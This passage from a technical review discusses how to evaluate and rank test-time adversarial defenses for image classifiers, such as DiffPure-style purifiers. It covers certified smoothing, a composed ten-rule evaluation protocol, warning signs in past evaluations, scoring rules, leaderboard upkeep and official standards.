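Certificates are fast enough to compute for a leaderboard to use them. In their CIFAR-10 tests, Lyu and colleagues used 50,000 noisy copies of each image, which took about 26 seconds per image on an A100 processor, compared with 12 seconds for ordinary smoothing. At that rate, all 10,000 test images would take about three days. The maintainers would have to fix the number of copies and the accepted chance of a wrong certificate, which Lyu and colleagues set at 5%. After that, no later attack could lower the score unless the code or the proof contained an error.

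The small radii are a bigger obstacle. Even if all 50,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet photograph get the same label, the evaluator can conclude only that the label's true probability is at least 99.994%, with a 5% chance of error. That certifies a radius of about 1.3/255 when σ is 0.5 and 2.5/255 when σ is 1.0. RobustBench's ImageNet limit is 4/255, so every entry tested with these settings would score zero at that limit.

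Certificates also cover few existing test-time defenses. DiffPure comes closest, because it adds noise first and then uses only the noisy image. If it took a vote over many purifications, the ordinary smoothing proof would apply to it. But its noise corresponds to a σ of only about 0.17, so even 50,000 unanimous votes would certify no more than about 3/255 on CIFAR-10. At the 2.22 seconds per purification reported in *CausalDiff*, those votes would take about 31 hours per image. The proof doesn't apply to GDMP, whose guidance uses the input without added noise, or to SOAP and Anti-Adversaries, which don't mask the input with noise.

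A leaderboard could rank smoothing methods against one another at small radii, but it couldn't rank them in the same column as models tested by attack, because certified accuracy is only a lower bound on robust accuracy.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that later versions of their theory could cover purifiers and defenses that optimise at test time. For a loop like SOAP's, this would probably mean adding noise to every update that uses the input. The noise would change how the defense behaves, so the certificate would apply to the noisy version, not the original.

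## What a shared protocol would have to specify, and who would maintain it

Automated searches and certificates can't yet replace attacks that people design for each defense. A shared protocol would therefore have to specify what those people should do and report, in enough detail that two teams testing the same defense get similar figures. Researchers have published a good deal of guidance since 2019, but most of it is about finding stronger attacks, and much less is about turning the results into a score.

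### Where the published guidance agrees and conflicts

Six documents cover most of the ground. The 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues and the 2020 study by Tramèr and colleagues deal with defenses in general. Croce and colleagues extended the checklist to test-time defenses in 2022. Lee and Kim's recommendations, the DiffBreak software by Kassis and colleagues and the MEFA framework by Du and colleagues are mainly about purifiers. In this table, a dash means that a document sets no rule:

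| Choice | Carlini and colleagues | Tramèr and colleagues | Croce and colleagues | Lee and Kim | Kassis and colleagues | Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | Full, except replaceable secrets | Full | Full, except random numbers | Full | Full | Full |
| Main attack | Strongest for this defense | Gradient attack with a loss built for this defense | APGD, then an attack built for this defense | PGD | AutoAttack | PGD or APGD |
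| Gradient | BPDA where needed | Full defense where possible | Full defense, otherwise BPDA | Full defense, otherwise a surrogate | Exact | Exact |
| Attacks without gradients | Score-based and label-only | Where gradients mislead | Score-based and label-only | – | – | – |
| Transfer attacks | Yes | – | Yes, including failed perturbations | – | – | – |
| Runs averaged per gradient | No number | No number | No number | 20 | 10 to 128 | 20 |
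| Score for a random defense | – | – | – | Mean of five evaluations | No failure in ten, and majority vote | One run, and average of 50 |
| Control over a batch | – | – | One image or all | – | – | – |
| Comparison with the static model | Yes | Yes | Yes, with running time | For SODEF | – | – |
| Test images | – | – | – | 512 | 256 | 510 |

The documents agree most closely on what to assume the attacker knows. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defense. Carlini and Wagner used such an attacker in 2017, but only to show that some defenses failed even against a weak attack of this kind, and they now discourage others from citing that paper to justify the assumption. The recent evaluations of CLIP defenses therefore depart from the field's oldest guidance.

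Carlini and colleagues let a defender keep a secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Fresh noise meets both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to the network's output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. A fixed seed would also have to meet both conditions.

The choice between AutoAttack and PGD matters less than it appears from the table. Lee and Kim found AutoAttack about 17 points weaker than PGD against DiffPure under the ℓ∞ limit, but only about two points weaker under the ℓ2 limit. Kassis and colleagues later got some of the lowest ℓ∞ figures with AutoAttack after correcting the gradients. A protocol could probably accept either attack if the evaluator computes the gradients properly.

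Researchers disagree about scoring. Kassis and colleagues count an image as broken if any of ten runs fails at any step, while Du and colleagues object that counting the first failure can make an attack look too strong. Croce and colleagues also suggest removing the randomness by fixing the seed at each attack step. When they did this with Mao and colleagues' purifier, measured robust accuracy fell from 58.4% to 56.4%. This two-point drop is larger than the one-point gap between the random version and its static model.

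The documents also differ on how much a checklist can help. Carlini and colleagues call the items on theirs neither necessary nor sufficient, and note that some of the strongest defenses of the time, including Mądry and colleagues' network, didn't satisfy all of them. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) calls the checklist one of the most effective procedures available but criticizes it for relying mainly on human experience.

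Tramèr and colleagues give a good example of that reliance. One of the thirteen defenses they examined used a separate adversarially trained detector for each class, and they thought at first that its designers had done everything right. The defense was simple, and the designers had tested the detectors in isolation and written an attack on the whole system. But their attack tried to raise the scores of all the wrong detectors at once, when an attacker needs to fool only one. Targeting each wrong class in turn lowered robust accuracy from 30% to 11%. A reviewer working through a checklist could easily have missed the flaw in the designers' attack.

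The guidance for purification defenses can be more specific because many purifiers have the same structure, a loop of differentiable steps followed by a classifier. A protocol could therefore specify most of the evaluation choices for purifiers and leave more to the evaluator for other defenses.

### A composed specification

No published protocol settles all these choices for test-time defenses of image classifiers, although researchers proposed a comparable one for language-model defenses in June 2026. The specification below combines the six documents with measured results from the literature. None of the researchers named here has endorsed it, and its numbers are reasonable defaults rather than established thresholds.

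1. Designers release their code, the weights of every network, and a script that runs the whole defense on one image. Carlini and colleagues report that the team that attacked a group of 2018 defenses spent five times longer rebuilding them than testing them. In the 2022 study, Croce and colleagues had to write their own version of Hedge Defense and search for undocumented settings of the closed-loop control method.

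2. Designers state the perturbation limit, any secrets, and how many attempts the attacker gets. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack breaks a defense only if it stays within the limit its designers claimed. Results under other limits, such as the LPIPS limit in DiffBreak, therefore go in separate columns.

3. The evaluator transfers APGD perturbations from the static model, including those that failed there, and runs a gradient attack through the full defense, aimed at each wrong class in turn. The evaluator also runs a score-based attack, a label-only attack and an attack designed for this particular defense. Transfer attacks alone are not enough. They left AID-Purifier with 56.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a direct attack left 43.8%. For SODEF, the transfer attack was the stronger one in the 2022 study.

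4. The evaluator computes exact gradients wherever the defense is differentiable, checks the code on a short loop, and compares the attack with BPDA and a surrogate at full length. This rule matters beyond diffusion models. DISCO, a purifier that doesn't use diffusion, had 47.18% robust accuracy under BPDA, and Lee and Kim lowered it to zero with direct gradients. If the defense is random, the evaluator keeps doubling the number of averaged runs until robust accuracy falls by less than one point.

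5. The evaluator saves one altered version of each image, runs the defense on it 50 times with fresh noise, and publishes the number of correct answers. Anyone can then calculate single-run, majority and resubmission accuracy. If several attacks produce candidates, the evaluator chooses among them with one set of runs and scores the chosen image with another. Otherwise the score would partly reflect bad luck in the first set. Unaltered images go through the same procedure.

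6. Designers of defenses that learn from several inputs state the batch size, the order of the images and what the model remembers. The evaluator tests an attacker who controls one image and an attacker who controls the whole batch. If a batch can mix users, the evaluator also measures accuracy on the other users' images.

7. The protocol sets a minimum number of attack steps but no maximum. The evaluator reports the total computing time and how much the defense slows each prediction. A defense too slow for the minimum stays unranked, so slowness cannot improve its position.

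8. The evaluator tests the static model inside the defense on the same images, and also lists a strong static model for comparison. Tramèr and colleagues show why with ME-Net, a defense that hides random pixels and reconstructs the image. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 32% accuracy under their attack, while adversarial training alone gives the same type of network more than 40%.

9. The evaluator publishes the results of basic checks on the attack. A failed check marks the score as unreliable until somebody explains it.

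10. Every score has a 95% interval. Comparisons between defenses use paired intervals, and the evaluator publishes the results for each image.

The fourth and fifth rules would change current practice most. Evaluators already have the techniques they need, but they rarely publish enough for a reader to recalculate the score under another rule.

### Warning signs in the original evaluations

The ninth rule may seem too simple to catch serious errors. Yet for seven of the nine defenses in the 2022 study, the designers' own results contained a warning sign. Croce and colleagues mention six of these, and the seventh comes from the attack results that SODEF's designers published:

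| Defense | Designers' result | Why it was suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| SOAP | A one-step attack often did better than PGD | More steps should help |
| Hedge Defense | PGD often did better than AutoAttack | The stronger suite should win |
| Mao and colleagues | AutoAttack left 67.79% accuracy, while a single 200-step attack left 63.83% | The stronger suite should win |
| Qian and colleagues | Perturbations from the defense's own static model worked less well than those from another model | The closer surrogate should work better |
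| AID-Purifier | An attack aware of the defense did no better than an unaware one | Knowledge should help |
| Anti-Adversaries | A label-only attack left 86.0% accuracy with and without the defense, against 88.0% on clean images | The attack barely worked even without the defense |
| SODEF | Square Attack did better than each gradient attack under the ℓ∞ limit | Gradients should help |

These warning signs are easier to see in hindsight, and they don't identify the fault. For Hedge Defense and Mao and colleagues' purifier, the likely cause was that AutoAttack returns clean images when it fails. But any of these results would have justified asking the designers for an explanation before publication.

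A similar check helped Tramèr and colleagues explain a suspicious result for a defense that detects adversarial images. The defense runs PGD on each incoming image and counts the steps needed to change its label. In its designers' tests, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time with the usual loss and more than 32% with another. Success rates for the two losses normally differ by a few points at most. Tramèr and colleagues read the code and found that PGD lacked its usual sign operation in both the attack and the defense. The designers said this was intentional, but their paper didn't define PGD, so the difference was visible only in the released code.

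Carlini and colleagues list further checks. As the perturbation limit rises, the attack should break more images until it breaks all of them. Doubling the number of attack steps should make little difference, and a new attack should work on defenses that are already known to fail. The first check would have flagged ReACT-CLIP, whose accuracy under attack hardly changed as the limit rose from 1/255 to 16/255.

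Slow defenses need smaller versions of some checks. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per image to confirm that random noise does worse than the attack. At the 10.56 seconds per image that the DiffPure paper reports, this would take 29 hours per image. A few hundred tries on a few images would be a weaker but practical test.

### The specification filled in for DiffPure

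DiffPure is the easiest purifier to use as an example because so many teams have attacked it. The entries below are for CIFAR-10 with the WideResNet-28-10 classifier, and come mostly from the attack by Du and colleagues:

| Rule | Current entry | What remains to be chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Pre-trained diffusion model and classifier; 100 denoising steps | Nothing |
| Threat model | ℓ∞ limit of 8/255; attacker knows everything except the noise | Number of attempts; any additional limits |
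| Attacks | 100 steps of PGD through the full defense | Whether attacks without gradients are worth running |
| Gradients | Exact, averaged over 20 runs | Whether 20 runs are enough |
| Score | 43.53% on one run; 41.76% with outputs averaged over 50 | Which score determines the ranking |
| Batches | Each image is independent | Nothing |
| Budget | Nine days for 510 images | Number of images |
| Static baseline | About 0% for the bare classifier; 66.56% for a strong static model | Which comparison matters |
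| Warning signs | The exact attack does better than BPDA and the surrogate | How thoroughly to test the effect of more steps |
| 95% interval | 37.5% to 46.0% for the 41.76% score | Nothing |

Most of the technical entries are close to settled. A second team following them would probably get a figure within a few points of the first team's, apart from differences due to the choice of images. The bare classifier's figure comes from Croce and colleagues' 2022 test of ADP, which used a network of the same type.

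The scoring rule has the largest effect. Using a larger classifier, Kassis and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 39.45% by majority vote over ten runs, but only 17.19% when a single failure counted against the defense. No experiment can settle which score should determine the ranking, because each fits a different deployment. The maintainers would have to specify which deployment the ranking is for, or publish several rankings.

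Clean accuracy has to follow the same rule. Kassis and colleagues list 89.06% clean accuracy, probably from single runs, beside the 17.19% under attack. The DiffHammer study found 76.56% clean accuracy over ten runs, and relative to that figure the attack lowers accuracy by about 59 points rather than 72.

The case for gradient-free attacks is weak here. Carlini and colleagues observed in 2019 that they fail most often on randomized models, so a failure against DiffPure, which is randomized, would reveal little. They also need many queries. Croce and colleagues allowed RayS 10,000 per image against Anti-Adversaries, as many as the random-noise check above uses. An evaluator could reasonably replace them with a surrogate attack, which independently checks the gradient code in much less time.

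The number of averaged runs is easier to settle by experiment. An evaluator could attack 100 images using 40 averaged runs instead of the 20 used for the current entry, and see whether the attack succeeds on more of them.

### Tuning a defense to a fixed suite

The main objection to any standard suite is that designers will adapt their defenses to it, as they have before. Carlini and colleagues point out that many defenses stop the one-step fast gradient sign method almost perfectly, because training against that attack can make a network produce misleading gradients around each image. They warn that even the strongest known attack is unlikely to remain the strongest once somebody tunes a defense against it.

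A designer can tune a defense to the standard test suite without meaning to. They may try twenty versions, test each with the suite and publish the best one. Some of that version's advantage may come from a weakness in the suite. If many designers did this, the leaderboard would gradually fill with defenses that exploit such weaknesses.

Requiring an adaptive attack doesn't remove the problem, because designers can treat that as a formality too. Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, yet they broke all thirteen defenses they examined. Designers also write less demanding attacks than someone who wants the defense to fail.

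Supporters of a standard suite can reply that it only has to be a minimum test, with an open challenge for anyone who can find a stronger attack. RobustBench's "best known" column shows that this can work, since later attacks removed the apparent gains of SODEF and MeanSparse. But it works only if outsiders actually attack the entries, and RobustML, which relied on volunteers, attracted too few.

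A leaderboard could show how many independent teams had attacked each defense and how much time they spent. Readers would then know whether a robust accuracy of 60% had held up against three serious attempts or only the standard suite. The maintainers could also draw the test images after a defense is submitted, which would prevent developers from tuning it to particular images but not to the attacks.

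Keeping one of the attacks secret would go further, but designers couldn't reproduce their score or check the attack for errors. The maintainers could publish each secret attack after a year and replace it, though they would need a steady supply of new ones.

The objection is much stronger against ranking defenses by the suite alone than against using the suite to reject them. An adversarial example that fools the defense is valid no matter how predictable the attack was, so a minimum suite can safely remove weak defenses even if it can't identify the best one.

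### Paying for tests and revising entries

Carlini and colleagues intended their checklist to be a living document and invited others to improve it. The published version is dated 18 February 2019, before any of the nine defenses in the 2022 study appeared. A leaderboard needs more upkeep than a checklist because somebody has to run attacks, reply to the defenses' designers and correct mistakes. None of the six documents says who should pay for this work.

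Computing time would be a large part of the burden. Du and colleagues needed nine days to attack DiffPure once on 510 images, using workstations with three small graphics processors each. Testing 20 similar purifiers under both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits would take about a year at that rate. Faster hardware would shorten this, but the maintainers would have to rerun at least some of the tests after every important improvement to the attack.

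The designers could do most of the computing by running the minimum suite and submitting the altered images along with the defense. The maintainers would rescore the images with fresh noise. This took Du and colleagues 27 seconds per image for their energy-based defense, so 1,000 images would take less than eight hours. The maintainers would also rerun the full attack on a random sample. Fifty images would take about 15 hours for DiffPure at the reported 18 minutes each.

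A sample of 50 would expose a large error, such as the gap between the 70.64% that DiffPure's designers reported and the recent figures near 42%. It couldn't reliably detect a five-point error. Designers would also have little reason to submit their most damaging images. So the maintainers would still need money for a thorough independent test of the leading entries, where small errors affect the ranking most.

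Designers seem to have little reason to volunteer their defenses for testing. All nine defenses in the 2022 study lost accuracy when somebody else tested them, so designers can expect a lower score than the one in their paper. A recognised score may compensate for this, as it seems to for static models. Conferences could do more by requiring the minimum suite for any paper that claims robustness at test time. They could also accept papers on defenses that don't help, which would make reporting a low score less damaging.

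Attackers need an incentive too. Tramèr and colleagues published a study of thirteen broken defenses, but breaking only one may not be enough for a paper. An annual round in which several teams attack all the new entries would give attackers a larger result to publish. Unlike the early NeurIPS competitions, the round could add its results to a permanent list, so that defenses from different years remained comparable.

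Revising an entry should be easy if challengers submit altered images. The maintainers would check that each image stays within the limit and run the defense on it with fresh noise. They would lower the score only if the paired interval showed a real drop, since the best of many similar submissions will sometimes look stronger by chance. The old score would stay visible with its date, and a repaired defense would get a new entry.

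Disputes may be rarer than expected. Before publishing, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen defenses and offered to share their code or adversarial examples. One team didn't reply, and all the others acknowledged that the attacks worked. Maintainers could do the same and give designers a few weeks to respond before changing a score.

### Official standards

Official documents don't yet supply a protocol, though one of them might help create demand for it. NIST AI 100-2, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2025 report on adversarial machine learning, defines common terms for attacks and mitigations. It is a taxonomy, so an evaluator can use it to describe a threat model but not to choose attack steps or a scoring rule.

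The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals more directly with measuring the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a 2021 technical report, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, which prove properties of a network mathematically. Such proofs are already difficult for a single large network, and a purifier may run a large network a hundred times with fresh noise before the image is classified.

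Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate, but it sets no perturbation limit, test or minimum score. It also requires the European Commission to work with specialist bodies to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

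None of these documents appears to contain specific rules for defenses that change the input or the model during a prediction, so a company could cite DiffPure's original 70.64% or a later figure near 42% without breaking a measurement rule. The AI Act's provision on benchmarks gives European institutions a reason to fund better measurement, and a public body could pay for independent tests more easily than a small group of volunteers could. But that body would still need researchers to write the attacks, and would have to accept that published scores may fall when researchers find better attacks.
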